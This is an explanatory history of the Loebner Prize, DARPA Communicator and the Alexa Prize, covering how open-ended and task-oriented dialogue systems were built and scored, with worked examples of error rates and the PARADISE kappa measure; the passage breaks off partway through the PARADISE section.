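# The Alexa Prize, the Loebner Prize and DARPA Communicator: what competitions achieved for open-ended dialogue

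## What is open-ended dialogue, and which competitions tried to advance it?

Open-ended dialogue, also called open-domain dialogue or social chat, is conversation between a person and a machine on any topic, with no task to complete. Task-oriented dialogue, by contrast, serves a defined purpose, such as booking a flight. Between 1991 and 2023, three large efforts tested conversational systems against one another. The Loebner Prize was a yearly contest in which programs tried to pass for human in typed conversation. DARPA Communicator was a research programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, whose participants built and compared automated telephone travel agents. In the Alexa Prize, university teams built chatbots, which Amazon called socialbots, for users of its voice assistant, Alexa.

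Free conversation with a machine is now ordinary. Large language models, neural networks trained on very large amounts of text, can follow instructions and chat about nearly anything. For most of those three decades, no program could do this. *Conversational AI*, Amazon's account of the first Alexa Prize (Ram, Prasad and colleagues, 2018), still described the best systems as far from natural everyday conversation.

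### Two kinds of dialogue

A caller booking a flight might say, "I need to be in Boston by noon on Tuesday." The system asks which city she is leaving from, she says Chicago, and the system offers a seven o'clock flight that lands at a quarter past ten. In an open-ended chat, someone might say, "I finally watched Casablanca last night," and the system might answer, "Did you want her to get on the plane?"

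Anyone with a timetable can check the first exchange. Either the flight leaves Chicago on Tuesday and lands in Boston before noon, or it doesn't. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, describe the usual machinery behind such a system. The designers write a frame, which is in effect a form, with slots for the departure city, the destination, the date and the time. The system asks questions until the slots are full, searches a database and reports back. Two scores follow almost automatically. The task success rate is the percentage of calls in which the system booked the right flight. The slot error rate is finer:

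slot error rate = (slots inserted + slots deleted + slots substituted) ÷ slots in the correct answer

If a caller gives a departure city, a destination, a day and an arrival time, and the system records Wednesday instead of Tuesday, the slot error rate is 1/4.

Longer tasks work the same way. *DARPA Communicator Evaluation*, by Walker, Rudnicky and colleagues, describes a test in which callers heard a recorded brief for a trip from Boston to Detroit on November 2nd, on to San Francisco on the 6th and home on the 11th. They had to fly Northwest Airlines throughout and find a compact rental car and a single downtown room in Detroit. The trip has many details, but an examiner can check each one.

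The reply about Casablanca has no such checklist. The system could reasonably have asked whether the user watches many old films, mentioned the song, or asked what took so long. Ram and colleagues give the example of a user asking a socialbot what it thinks of Barack Obama, a question they say has "hundreds of distinct, valid, and reasonable responses". A program that compared each reply with one stored model answer would mark nearly all the good ones wrong.

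People can judge the dialogue instead, as they did in some form in all three efforts, but this doesn't remove the difficulty. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues, 2019) notes that even if everyone agrees a good system gives appropriate replies, it remains unclear what "appropriate" means for a particular system or how to measure it. For example, "I don't know" makes sense after almost any remark but contributes very little to a conversation. One remedy the survey describes is to have raters score each reply both for whether it makes sense and for whether it is specific to what the user said.

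Dialogue length is also hard to use as a measure of quality. Deriu and colleagues list short dialogues as typical of task-oriented systems and long ones as typical of conversational agents, so length counts against the first kind of system and in favour of the second. Ten minutes is too long for a call to change one flight, but a ten-minute conversation about films may be a good one, or the user may have spent half of it repeating herself.

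It is tempting to think that a narrow topic turns a chat into a task. Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, argues that it does not. Finance is a domain, he writes, while withdrawing money from a bank account is a task. A system that has to discuss nothing but finance must still cope with whatever a person might say about it, and there is still no right answer at the end. (Question answering sits somewhere between the two kinds, and Deriu and colleagues give it a class of its own.)

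### One spoken turn, step by step

The spoken systems in these efforts used a chain of components to handle each turn, such as a caller saying, "I want to fly to Boston on Tuesday morning."

1. Speech recognition turns the sound into text. A recogniser may return several candidate sentences, with scores for how confident it is in the words.
2. Language understanding extracts what the rest of the system needs: the subject is air travel, the caller wants a flight, the destination is Boston, the day is Tuesday and the time is morning.
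3. The dialogue manager decides what the system should do or talk about next. It adds the new information to whatever the caller gave earlier, finds the departure city missing and chooses to ask for it.
4. Response generation puts that decision into words. In the simplest systems this means fetching a sentence that somebody wrote in advance, such as "From what city are you leaving?"
5. Speech synthesis reads the sentence aloud.

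Jurafsky and Martin count six components, because they split the dialogue manager into one part that tracks the state of the conversation and another that picks the next act.

The first step causes a great deal of trouble, and the standard measure of that trouble is the word error rate:

word error rate = (words substituted + words deleted + words inserted) ÷ words spoken

*Effects of Speech Recognition Accuracy on the Performance of DARPA Communicator* (Sanders and Le, 2004) gives an example in which the user says "I want to recognize speech" and the system transcribes this as "I want to wreck a nice beach". Two substitutions and two insertions over five spoken words make a word error rate of 80 per cent. The rate can exceed 100 per cent if the recogniser inserts enough words.

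A booking system can guard against mishearing by checking what the caller said. If its confidence is low, it can ask the caller to repeat. If its confidence is moderate, it can ask, "Boston, is that correct?" If it is fairly sure, it can include the city in the next question ("When do you want to travel to Boston?"), which gives the caller a chance to object. Checking every remark this way would make a chat tedious. Speech is also harder to recognise in a chat. Ram and colleagues note that free-form speech does not fit a command-like structure, so many more word combinations are plausible, and that people use names and words outside the system's vocabulary.

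The third step differs most between the two kinds of dialogue. If a user says "I finally watched Casablanca last night", language understanding can pick out the title, the topic and perhaps the mood. But the dialogue manager has no empty slot from which to work out its next question, so it has to find something worth saying.

The parts of this chain that entrants built varied by competition. For the Alexa Prize, Amazon supplied the speech recogniser and synthesiser, and the teams built the components in between, working from text and never receiving the raw audio. The Communicator groups shared a software architecture from MIT, Galaxy-II, but Walker, Aberdeen and colleagues report in *DARPA communicator dialog travel planning systems* that the groups' systems used different modules for recognition, understanding, dialogue management and synthesis. At the first Loebner contest everybody typed,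 so the programs did not need speech recognition or synthesis.

### Turing's game and ELIZA

The Loebner Prize took its format from a thought experiment in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, by the mathematician Alan Turing (1950). Turing starts with a parlour game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead him and the woman tries to help. He then gives the man's part to a machine and asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often. He chose questions and answers because they can introduce "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". His examples include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, which the witness declines, and the addition of two five-digit numbers, which the witness gets wrong after a pause of about thirty seconds. Turing predicted that in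 about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. Amazon's scientists considered this test for the Alexa Prize but decided against it because their users knew they were talking to a machine and the aim was to give them a good conversation.

The other ancestor is ELIZA, which IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* describes as the first chatbot and says Joseph Weizenbaum built at MIT between 1964 and 1966. Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* (1966) explains that the program scans a typed sentence for keywords and uses a template tied to the most important one to rearrange the sentence. Given "It seems that you hate me", it can drop the opening, swap the pronouns and add a stock phrase to produce "What makes you think I hate you", without knowing what hating is. If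 it finds no keyword, it can reply with something like "Please go on" or return to an earlier remark. Weizenbaum gave it the manner of a psychotherapist because a therapist may pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the doctor says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the doctor has a reason. Some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, which Weizenbaum called "a striking form of Turing's test". But he wrote that the crucial test of understanding is whether the listener can draw valid conclusions from what it hears, and that being able to keep a conversation going proves little.

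That warning is relevant to any contest that rewards a program for fooling people or for keeping them talking. The technique lasted a long time. Shieber found ELIZA's tricks throughout the 1991 programs, and most of the 2017 Alexa Prize teams used ELIZA or later template-based systems for some of their replies.

### The three efforts compared

Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, founded the Loebner Prize. The first contest took place at Boston's Computer Museum in November 1991. Shieber, one of the referees, reports that the organisers recruited judges through a newspaper job advertisement and wanted people with no special expertise in computer science.

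Communicator only partly fits with the other two, because it was a research programme with shared evaluations and no winner's prize, and its systems handled travel planning, not small talk. Levin, Narayanan and colleagues (2000), in *The AT&T DARPA Communicator Mixed-Initiative Spoken Dialog System*, date its launch to 1999. Walker, Aberdeen and Sanders (2002), in *2000 Communicator Evaluation*, describe an original plan that went beyond the telephone to interfaces combining speech with maps, pointing and gesture, though the 2000 and 2001 evaluations tested speech alone. The programme is a predecessor of the Alexa Prize more in method than in aim. It matters to the history of open-ended dialogue because it had paid callers try many spoken systems on a common task and scored those systems in a common way.

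Amazon announced the Alexa Prize in September 2016 and opened the first socialbots to the public in May 2017. A customer who said "Alexa, let's chat" reached one of them at random, without learning which university had built it. Hakkani-Tür's *Alexa Prize Socialbot Grand Challenge* describes much the same arrangement for the third contest, in 2019 and 2020.

| | Loebner Prize | DARPA Communicator | Alexa Prize |
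|---|---|---|---|
| Years | First held in 1991, then yearly | Launched in 1999; shared evaluations in 2000 and 2001 | Announced in 2016; contests between 2017 and 2023 |
| Sponsor | Hugh Loebner, with outside grants for the first contest | US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency | Amazon |
| Entrants | Six programs in 1991, three in 1992 | Nine systems in 2000 and eight in 2001, from companies, universities and research institutes | University teams: fifteen live socialbots in 2017, ten teams in 2019–20 |
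| What the systems had to do | Pass for human in typed conversation | Plan trips by telephone, with hotels and cars in the harder cases | Hold a coherent and engaging spoken chat, with 20 minutes as the long-term goal |
| Who judged | Ten members of the public in 1991 | Paid callers, who filled in questionnaires; researchers also took measurements from the calls | Alexa customers, who gave 1 to 5 stars; Amazon also picked some finalists |
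| What was at stake | $1,500 in 1991; $100,000 reserved for a program that passed the full Turing test | Research funding | A $2.5 million competition in 2017, with grants and technical support for teams |

The most obvious benefit of such a competition is a common task with comparable scores. In Communicator's first evaluation, each caller was meant to try all nine systems and answer the same questionnaire after every call, so differences in scores depended less on who was calling. Competitions can also provide resources. Amazon gave its teams research grants, devices, free computing, and users whom universities could hardly have found by themselves. Hakkani-Tür names the scarcity of data from real conversations as one of the main obstacles to research, and customers spent more than 40,000 hours talking to the socialbots of the first contest.

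The attention that competitions attract is a more doubtful benefit. After the first Loebner contest, one newspaper ran the headline "Computer fools half of human panel", and Shieber complained that such events produce publicity when the field needs public understanding.

Shieber did not object to technology prizes in general. His model of a good one is the Kremer prize of 1959, which offered £5,000 for the first human-powered flight around a half-mile figure-eight course. The Gossamer Condor won it in 1977. Shieber thinks the prize worked because its purpose was clear and the task was just beyond what engineers could already do. The three dialogue efforts started at different distances from their goals. Communicator's callers were already completing bookings in the first evaluation. Amazon's scientists expected that it would take several years to build a system that could hold a twenty-minute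 conversation, so they planned a multi-year competition. The Loebner committee knew before its contest began that no program had any chance at the game Turing described, and it changed the rules so that programs could compete.

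## What did the Loebner Prize reward, and what did it produce?

The committee behind the first Loebner contest added two rules to Turing's game. Each terminal had a single topic, and the judges had to converse naturally, without "trickery or guile". The plan was for ten terminals, six running programs and four staffed by confederates, the people whom the judges had to tell apart from the programs. On the day of the contest, 8 November 1991, some of the confederates' rented computers did not work. According to Shieber, the organisers gave up on repairs after almost two hours and began with only two confederates. They also cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven to suit the reporters' deadlines.

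Each of the ten judges ranked the terminals from least to most human, and the program with the best average rank won. Each judge also drew a line through the ranking to separate the terminals they thought were machines from those they thought were people. This line did not affect the prize, but the headline about a computer fooling half the panel was based on it.

### Whimsy and Shakespeare

Both confederates ranked above all six programs on average. The best program was PC Therapist, by Joseph Weintraub, whose topic was "whimsical conversation". Five judges thought it was human. Two thought the same of a program about relationship trouble by Kenneth Colby, and one was fooled by a program that imitated a seven-year-old. In total, judges mistook a program for a human in eight of sixty verdicts, or about 13 per cent.

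Weintraub had chosen his topic well, because irrelevant answers could pass as whimsy. When a judge mentioned the dreary weather and asked for a joke, PC Therapist replied that everybody talks about the weather but nobody does much about it, asked why the judge was now ready for some fun, and groaned. A program that was supposed to discuss Burgundy wine could not have answered like this without seeming to fail. Shieber calls the trick "PARRY's finesse", after Colby's earlier program, which imitated a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists who read transcripts could tell PARRY from real patients no better than chance, and the usual explanation is that real paranoid patients also give irrelevant answers.

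The ban on trickery also helped the programs. At the press conference, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have exposed his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, and then suggested asking the same question several times, but the ban ruled out both.

Cynthia Clay, one of the two confederates, was a writer who knew a great deal about Shakespeare, and at least one judge took her for a machine because no human "would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare". *Turing Test, Etc* (Seibel, 1992), which draws on the printed transcripts and an interview with Clay, adds that nearly every judge asked for her favourite play and that she named a different one each time to amuse herself. Shieber reports that three judges took Clay for a computer and that the other confederate, Lisette Gozo, ranked as most human, while Seibel reports that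 two judges made the mistake and that Clay ranked first. The judges seem to have expected a machine to be a store of facts, so they suspected an expert and took a program that talked nonsense for a person joking.

The judges had little relevant experience. Seibel reports that applicants for the job chatted with ELIZA on a laptop with no wires attached, and that over half of them said they had been talking to a person. The instructions made mistakes more likely. The organisers had told the judges that at least two terminals had people behind them, and after the breakdown exactly two did. A judge who took Clay for a program and followed the instructions therefore had to call some program a person. Robert Epstein, the psychologist who directed the contest, answered that this could have forced only two of the eight errors, though that is still a quarter of them.

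### From closed topics to open ones

PC Therapist won again in December 1992, with the topic "men vs. women", and a third time in 1993, with "liberal or conservative". Teacher Magazine's *Answers* (1994) lists three programs and five people for the 1993 contest. Judges mistook two of the people, who were discussing abortion and martial arts, for software. Education Week (1994) describes referees walking around the room to keep the judges on each terminal's topic.

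Thomas Whalen ended Weintraub's run in 1994 with a program called TIPS. Whalen built systems that answered ordinary-language questions about one subject, so the contest's restriction on topics suited him. In 1995 the organisers dropped that restriction, and judges could ask about anything or type gibberish. *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating* (Hutchens, 1997) reports that the programs did considerably worse, and that most of the judges were now computer journalists, who knew how to catch a program out. Weintraub won anyway. Loebner's terms required a prize every year, however poor the entries.

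The length of the conversations kept changing. Judges had five minutes with each hidden partner in 2003 and more than twenty with each pair of program and person from 2004 to 2007. They went back to five minutes for a pair in 2008 and 2009, then had 25 from 2010. These are some of the better-documented results:

| Year | Format | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | One topic per terminal, about 7 minutes each | PC Therapist won; 5 of 10 judges took it for a person |
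| 1993 | One topic per terminal | PC Therapist won; judges took two of the five people for programs |
| 2001 | Any topic | ALICE won with 14 points; a program called Eugene scored 10 |
| 2008 | Any topic, 5 minutes with a program and a person side by side | Elbot won and fooled 3 of 12 judges; Eugene Goostman and Ultra Hal fooled one each |
| 2014 | Any topic, 25 minutes side by side | Rose won with an average rank of 1; Izar had 2.25, Uberbot 3.25 and Mitsuku 3.5 |
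| 2019 | Members of the public chatted with 17 programs, knowing what they were | Mitsuku won |

The 2001 scores come from a results table that the University of Miami reproduces. That year's contest took place at London's Science Museum. *'Chatterbots' Fail to Fool the Judges* (de Aenlle, 2001) reported that the programs were still far from human conversation.

Loebner offered a bronze medal and a few thousand dollars each year, plus two larger prizes that nobody ever won. Accounts differ on what the $25,000 silver prize required. The Dartmouth's *College hosts computer IQ contest* (2000) describes it as a reward for the first program that nobody could tell from a person after five minutes of typed conversation. Jeffy124, a reader of the technology site Slashdot, wrote in *ALICE Takes Medal At AI Competition* (2001) that a program had to convince half the judges, which ALICE failed to do.

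The $100,000 prize became harder to win after the original committee resigned, because Loebner then required the winner to handle sound and pictures as well. In a message to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, Loebner (2001) explained that he thought Turing had meant the test to be broad, and that he would have liked to require robotics too. Hutchens complained that no program of the time could deal with sound and pictures, so the new rule removed the main reason to enter.

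The contest also changed hosts often. Salon's *Artificial stupidity* (2003) counts nine venues in eleven years. The Science Museum had agreed to host it for 44 years but withdrew after one. Loebner held it in his New York apartment in 2004 and 2005. The AISB, a British society for AI research, brought it to Bletchley Park in 2014 and ran the last contest in the traditional format there in 2018, two years after Loebner's death. The 2019 event, in Swansea, had no confederates. Visitors, including schoolchildren, knew they were talking to programs and voted for the most humanlike chatbot and the best overall. Amazon had also chosen by then not to use deception. No contest followed, and the prize had ended by 2020.

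### How the programs worked

Nearly all the winners relied on pattern matching, the technique behind ELIZA. Suppose a judge types, "You are boring. Do you have any pets?"

1. The program splits the input into sentences and compares "You are boring" with its patterns. One of them is "you are (y)", where (y) stands for whatever comes next. It matches, and the program stores "boring" as (y).
2. The program picks one of the replies attached to that pattern and inserts the stored word. *How my program passed the Turing Test* prints such a list from an online chatbot, including "i know i am (y) dont rub it in". The judge reads, "I know I am boring, don't rub it in." The joke works just as well with "late" or "a liar", and the program needs no information about what any of these words mean.
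3. "Do you have any pets?" contains the keyword "pets", which calls up a stored line such as, "I had a dog, but my neighbour has him now." The programmer wrote it because almost anybody would ask the same thing next.
4. The judge asks what happened. The program has the next part of the story ready under "what happened", "why" and "neighbour", and for as long as the judge stays curious about the dog, the conversation hangs together.
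5. If nothing matches, the program turns the judge's own words into a question or changes the subject to one for which it has replies.

The method fails when a word means something the programmer did not expect. In 1995 a judge asked PC Therapist who Muddy Waters was, and it replied with a saying about people who drink only water. That year TIPS played a cleaner accused of stealing a radio. When the character complained of a bad stomach and the judge asked whether he was taking Pepto, a stomach medicine, he replied indignantly that he had never stolen anything in his life, probably because the program reacted to the word "taking". Echoing a judge's words with the pronouns swapped also fails on phrases like "aren't you". A 1991 reply from PC Therapist included the words "I am trying to make this difficult for you aren't i?"

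TIPS still had a better design than most. Whalen gave his cleaner a narrow life to limit the conversation. The man could barely read, so he knew no books or newspapers, and he worked nights, so he missed prime-time television. Whalen also gave him a grievance, hoping the judges would ask about it, but in the open contest they mostly preferred their own topics. According to Hutchens's summary, Whalen concluded that judges disliked hearing "I don't know" and more readily tolerated an irrelevant answer. They agreed that his program had the best-defined personality but gave it no credit for that. Whalen refused to use non sequiturs, and he thought this was why he kept losing to Weintraub.

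Michael Mauldin of Carnegie Mellon University spent four years developing his contest program with the help of people on TinyMUDs, text-based online worlds where players explore and chat by typing. His best-known robot there was Julia, which Foner's *What's an Agent, Anyway?* uses as a model example of a software agent. Julia could also store a map of the world, and *A peek at Julia's implementation* calls her a fair simulation of a personality, at least on superficial inspection. For the contests, Mauldin arranged remarks on a topic in a network. A matching phrase from the judge made a remark more likely to come up, and each remark the program used made related ones more likely too, so the conversation could drift between points as a person's does. His 1993 entry, on pets, finished behind the other two programs.

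Hutchens tried to win the 1996 contest with as little work as possible. He allowed himself the month of February and began by reading the transcripts of earlier contests. He found that programs gave themselves away most by repeating themselves word for word, that long replies seemed more human than short ones, and that most questions started in a few predictable ways. He wrote a program called HeX, which looked first for a stored reply that it had not yet used. If it found none, it checked for common traps, such as sums and nonsense words, and answered them with a joke. It then tried a text generator called MegaHAL, and if MegaHAL produced nothing acceptable, it filled in one of several hundred templates. For example, HeX could turn "What is a glooble?" into "I don't know what a glooble is".

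Hutchens and Alder (1998), in *Introducing MegaHAL*, call such programs conversation simulators, which give the appearance of conversing. MegaHAL was the odd one out because it learned from text. It counted which words followed each pair of words:

probability of the next word = (times the pair came before that word) ÷ (times the pair came before any word)

If "the cat" came before "sat" three times in the text and before "ran" once, the program would continue "the cat" with "sat" three times out of four. Hutchens had it favour sentences containing keywords from the user's last message, so that its output would look like an answer. It mostly produced nonsense. He trained MegaHAL on old Loebner transcripts and entered it separately for fun, expecting it to come last. HeX won the prize. Hutchens had written before the contest that something was wrong with it if a month's work could beat programs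 that had taken years.

Richard Wallace's ALICE, which won in 2000, 2001 and 2004, used pattern matching on a much larger scale. Salon's *Artificial stupidity, Part 2* (2003) calls it "Eliza on steroids". *The Anatomy of A.L.I.C.E* describes AIML (Artificial Intelligence Markup Language), the language Wallace designed for ALICE. An AIML rule pairs a pattern with a reply, and a star in the pattern stands for any words. A rule can also rewrite the input and match it again. "Do you know who Socrates is?" becomes "Who is Socrates?", so the programmer can write one answer for many phrasings. A rule can also depend on what the program has just said, which helps with a bare "yes" or "why?". Wallace's theory was that people mostly respond to one another in stock ways too.

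Steve Worswick wrote Mitsuku in AIML as well. It won in 2013 and then every year from 2016 to 2019, a record five times. He added some stored facts about objects to the usual replies. If someone asked whether it could eat a house, Mitsuku could look up what houses are made of, find brick, and say no. Researchers later compared neural network chatbots with Mitsuku, but its conversation came mainly from rules written by hand over many years.

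### Was the contest worth holding?

The contest's stated aim was to further "the scientific understanding of complex human behavior", and Shieber could not see how it would. Turing's argument depends on a judge being free to raise any subject. The 1991 rules limited each program to one subject of its author's choosing, so winning proved nothing about intelligence. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who chaired the prize committee, suggested to Shieber that the contest might teach something about social psychology in the meantime. Shieber replied that nobody had designed it as a controlled experiment.

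The contest did a little better on this point than he expected, because its transcripts were of some use to research, though only as a by-product. *Turing and Grice on rationality* (Speranza, 2015) describes how Ayse Saygin used transcripts from the 1994 to 1999 contests to study breaches of the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of conversation, such as the rule to stay relevant. Saygin found significant differences between the responses of participants who knew that computers were involved and those who did not.

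Shieber also thought there was no sensible line between a fair question and a trick. The referees decided that a judge could say anything one might say to a stranger on an aeroplane. That allowed "Are there any zoos in Washington?" but not "Is Washington bigger than a breadbasket?", and a question about marmosets would be open to debate. When a judge asked Clay why people called the politician Mario Cuomo "Hamlet on the Hudson", the referees were unsure whether the question still counted as being about Shakespeare. She answered "His brooding" and returned to the plays.

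The 1995 contest dealt with that complaint by opening the topics. In *Letters*, his response to Salon's articles, Loebner (2003) himself called the restriction "horrible" and asked how the current contest differed from Turing's game. But the change did not bring better programs, and PC Therapist won under the new rules as it had under the old ones. The restriction may even have been useful, since it led to the 1994 win of Whalen, whose program answered questions about a subject, an ability with practical uses.

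The remaining complaint is that the contest came too early. Shieber imagines a yearly prize for human-powered flight, founded in 1492 and awarded to whoever gets highest off the ground. A man with springs on his shoes wins the first contest. A year is too short to invent the wing, so everybody builds bigger springs for the next one. Twenty-five years later, the head of the committee announces that human-powered flight has made little progress. Leonardo da Vinci has meanwhile been studying anatomy and the flight of birds, but none of that work has helped anyone jump higher. Epstein had just said that conversation programs had made similarly little progress since ELIZA.

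Shieber proposed giving the money instead for discoveries that a panel of experts thought important, and only in years when there was such a discovery. He doubted that any change to the rules would help. He thought a test easy enough for the programs of the day would reward engineering tricks, and he saw this happening in DARPA's contests for software that extracted information from text.

Loebner's reply, *Why a Loebner Prize*, gives three reasons for founding it. He wanted somebody to try the Turing test after decades of talk. He hoped to advance AI and measure its progress, because he looked forward to machines doing all the work and to "total unemployment". And as a sociologist, he was curious whether one person with a prize could set a whole field in motion. Holding the contest every year was meant to answer Shieber's worry about time, since an entrant could spend several years on an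 ambitious program and still have a prize to compete for. On springs, Loebner replied that Mozart had complained of a sore backside after a journey by mail coach, and that better springs would have been worth having.

He was right that he had got people to try the test, but his hope for long-term work was largely unmet. Some entrants did spend years on their programs, but mostly on collecting more replies, and in 1996 Hutchens beat them with a program he wrote in a month. After watching the contest for seventeen years, Epstein still wrote in Epstein, Roberts and Beber's *Parsing the Turing Test* (2008) that by some measures such programs had made "relatively little progress since ELIZA". Large language models have since passed versions of Turing's game, and they grew out of research outside the contest, roughly as Shieber had expected.

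The serious laboratories did not know how to build a program that could converse either. Discover (1992) reports that the AI researcher Doug Lenat dismissed the contest almost out of hand. Lenat was entering ten million facts into his own program and expected it to learn by reading books and hold conversations by 1994, but it could not. The entry that most resembled a modern language model was probably MegaHAL, which used text to work out which word should come next. Its creator entered it as a joke, and the judges had no reason to prefer it, because at the contest it conversed worse than a program that used a list of prepared jokes.

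Loebner's claim that the contest would measure the state of the art is the weakest part of his case. A ranking shows only which of that year's entries the judges liked best, and the judges, time limits and rules kept changing. There were also very few judges. Elbot fooled three out of twelve in 2008, close to the 30 per cent implied by Turing's prediction, but with so few judges the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 5 to 57 per cent. In 2011 a panel of children judged the same four finalists as the adults and ranked the adults' winner, Rosette, last. Mitsuku won in 2013, came last of four in 2014 and won again in 2016, swings that are hard to attribute to changes in the program.

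### Minsky's $100 and Dennett's school figures

In 1995 Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the founders of AI, offered $100 on an internet forum to anyone who could get Loebner to revoke his "stupid prize" and end an "obnoxious and unproductive annual publicity campaign". Loebner replied that the contest would end only when somebody won the grand prize. Minsky would then owe the winner $100, so Loebner put out a press release calling him a co-sponsor.

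It was a good joke but did nothing to answer the charge. The contest attracted publicity out of proportion to its results, and Weintraub advertised his program as the "first to pass the Turing Test". Minsky's description of the contest as "unproductive" is fair if he meant research on language understanding. But he offered no evidence that it drew researchers away from better work, and it probably didn't, since very few entered.

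Dennett wanted to keep the contest but make it harder. He compared it to a race down a mountain that the first car to drive over the cliff can win. In remarks that Salon quotes, he said laboratories stayed away because passing the test took "too much Disney and not enough science". He and the computer scientist Danny Bobrow proposed a qualifying round like the compulsory figures that ice skaters once had to trace. Programs would have to work out what pronouns referred to, or follow arguments with an unstated premise, and only those that did well would chat with the judges. Loebner refused, and Dennett and the rest of the committee resigned.

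Loebner denied interfering. He said he insisted only on a contest every year and had left each host free to run it as it saw fit. But his gift also required that the rules be acceptable to him, and Salon's reporter could not find anyone who agreed with his account of his role. Robby Garner, who had won twice, recalled asking him to let programs compete over the internet, where most chatbots already were by 2002. Loebner objected on the phone for 15 minutes, and he did not allow web-based programs until 2008.

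Nobody tried Dennett's round, so we can't know whether it would have worked. In 2007 Loebner did something faintly similar when he asked entrants screening questions, such as what a hammer is for and whether a train or a plane is faster. Some tested whether a program remembered what had come earlier in the conversation. Dennett had wanted to keep out entries that relied on tricks alone, but these questions could not do that, because a program could get in without answering them sensibly. A strict version might have left the contest with no entrants for several years. Dennett would have accepted that, since he had been willing to postpone the contest, but Loebner would have refused.

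Dennett later softened, writing in his foreword to the book by Epstein and colleagues that the contests had brought "important and unanticipated observations" to light about what machines can do and how subtle thinking is. Other supporters of the Turing test remained disappointed with the prize. Shah (2010), who had helped to organise the 2006 and 2008 contests, compared it with DARPA's 2007 race for driverless cars in traffic, found that the prize had achieved nothing similar, and called for teams that combined several sciences.

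The best case for the prize comes from the people who entered it. Anyone could enter, and it gave hobbyists without a laboratory a deadline, an audience and a little money. Hutchens thought the contest was doomed, but he wrote that building his two entries had taught him a great deal about how language works, and he planned to enter again. Wallace said the yearly prize "certainly motivated" him. He released AIML as free software, and Worswick was winning the contest with a program written in AIML more than a decade after ALICE's first medal.

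## How did DARPA Communicator measure dialogue, and what did it find?

The DARPA Communicator researchers wanted to explain why users preferred one system to another, whereas the Loebner judges only had to rank programs. They collected 1,904 calls to automated travel agents, asked the callers how satisfied they were, and estimated how strongly satisfaction was associated with a completed booking, a short call and accurate speech recognition.

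Walker and colleagues illustrate the programme's goal with a challenge problem. A traveller driving to Denver airport at eight on a Friday night has a meeting in San Diego at 8:30 on Monday morning and another at 7:30 on Tuesday, and has to be in Monterey by three that afternoon. She pulls over and takes out a device that she can talk to and point at. Within ten minutes she has to book flights, hotels and cars, discover a conflict in her schedule, and dictate an e-mail telling the group about the change.

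### From ATIS to whole conversations

DARPA had tested speech systems on air travel before Communicator. In the early 1990s, the common task for its spoken language research was the Air Travel Information System (ATIS), which Hirschman, Bates and colleagues describe in *Multi-Site Data Collection and Evaluation in Spoken Language Understanding*. Several laboratories pooled recordings of people asking a flight database questions, and every laboratory's system was then tested on the same set of new questions.

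The first trial used pairs of one query and one response. Hirschman, Dahl and colleagues explain in *Beyond Class A* that the participants deliberately limited the problem to database queries. This made scoring easy, because the right answer to "Which flights leave Boston for Denver before noon?" is a set of database rows, and a program can compare a system's rows with the stored ones.

A travel agent also has to ask questions, and these can't be scored against stored answers because one good agent may ask for the date first and another for the destination. Communicator therefore kept the subject of air travel and the shared evaluation but scored the whole call.

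The shared architecture, Galaxy-II, used a central hub to pass messages between components. A laboratory could use another's recogniser without rewriting the rest of its own system, as long as the recogniser sent its results in the agreed form. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that helped MIT to adapt the architecture, entered a system in the 2000 evaluation to demonstrate that components could be swapped in this way. The other groups mostly kept their own modules. MITRE's standard format for log files probably mattered more to the evaluation, because all the systems recorded turns, timings and recognition results in the same way. Sanders and Le add that the programme's toolkits made it much easier for newcomers to build a dialogue system.

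Communicator systems also had to support mixed initiative, meaning that either side can steer the conversation. Suppose the system opens with "What trip would you like to take?" and the caller says, "Boston to Denver, on Tuesday." The system has two cities and a day, so it asks what time she wants to leave. She replies, "Does American fly there?" The system has to answer her, remember that she may prefer American, and then return to the departure time. A system that accepted only times at that point would have told her it did not understand.

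Callers did not always take the opportunity. In *Evaluation Results for the Talk'n'Travel System*, Stallard reports that the entry from BBN, a research company in Massachusetts, opened the first three sessions with "How can I help you?" People tended to reply with things like "I want to plan a trip", which gave no details. BBN changed the prompt to "What trip would you like to take?", and 70 per cent of the replies then gave useful details. But in a fifth of all sessions, the caller turned down several flights in a row because they wanted something they had never mentioned, such as a particular airline. Stallard suspected that these callers underestimated the system, perhaps because its voice sounded robotic.

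### PARADISE

Communicator's evaluation method came from AT&T. Walker, Litman and colleagues introduce it in *PARADISE* with the example of two systems that gave out Italian train times. One confirmed everything the caller said by asking questions such as "Do you want to go from Trento to Milano? Yes or No?" The other included what it had recognized in its next question and relied on the caller to correct any mistakes. The first system gave more callers the right train times, but its conversations were about twice as long. The researchers who had compared the systems could not tell which was better, because they did not know how much accuracy callers would give up for a shorter conversation.

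PARADISE, short for Paradigm for Dialogue System Evaluation, uses callers' own opinions to decide how much weight each measure of a dialogue should get. The evaluator first writes the task as a table of attributes and values. For the train service, the attributes are the departure city, the arrival city, the part of the day and the exact departure time. A caller told to find an evening train from Torino to Milano should finish with "Torino, Milano, evening, 8 p.m." The evaluator compares these values with the ones the caller and the system settled on. The comparison covers only the final values, so a system can earn full marks whether it checks everything or nothing along the way.

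Some matches will happen by luck, especially if there are few possible answers. PARADISE corrects for this with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the share of values that match the key, and P(E) is the share that would match by chance. A kappa of 1 means every value was right, and 0 means the system did no better than chance. To estimate P(E), the evaluator calculates the fraction of all entries in the keys that each possible value makes up, then adds the squares of those fractions.

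The paper uses made-up data, loosely modelled on the Italian results, with 100 calls to each system and so 400 values to check. Chance agreement comes to 0.079. The careful system gets 318 values right, so P(A) is 0.795 and

κ = (0.795 − 0.079) / (1 − 0.079) = 0.777

The quicker system gets 236 right, which gives a kappa of 0.555.

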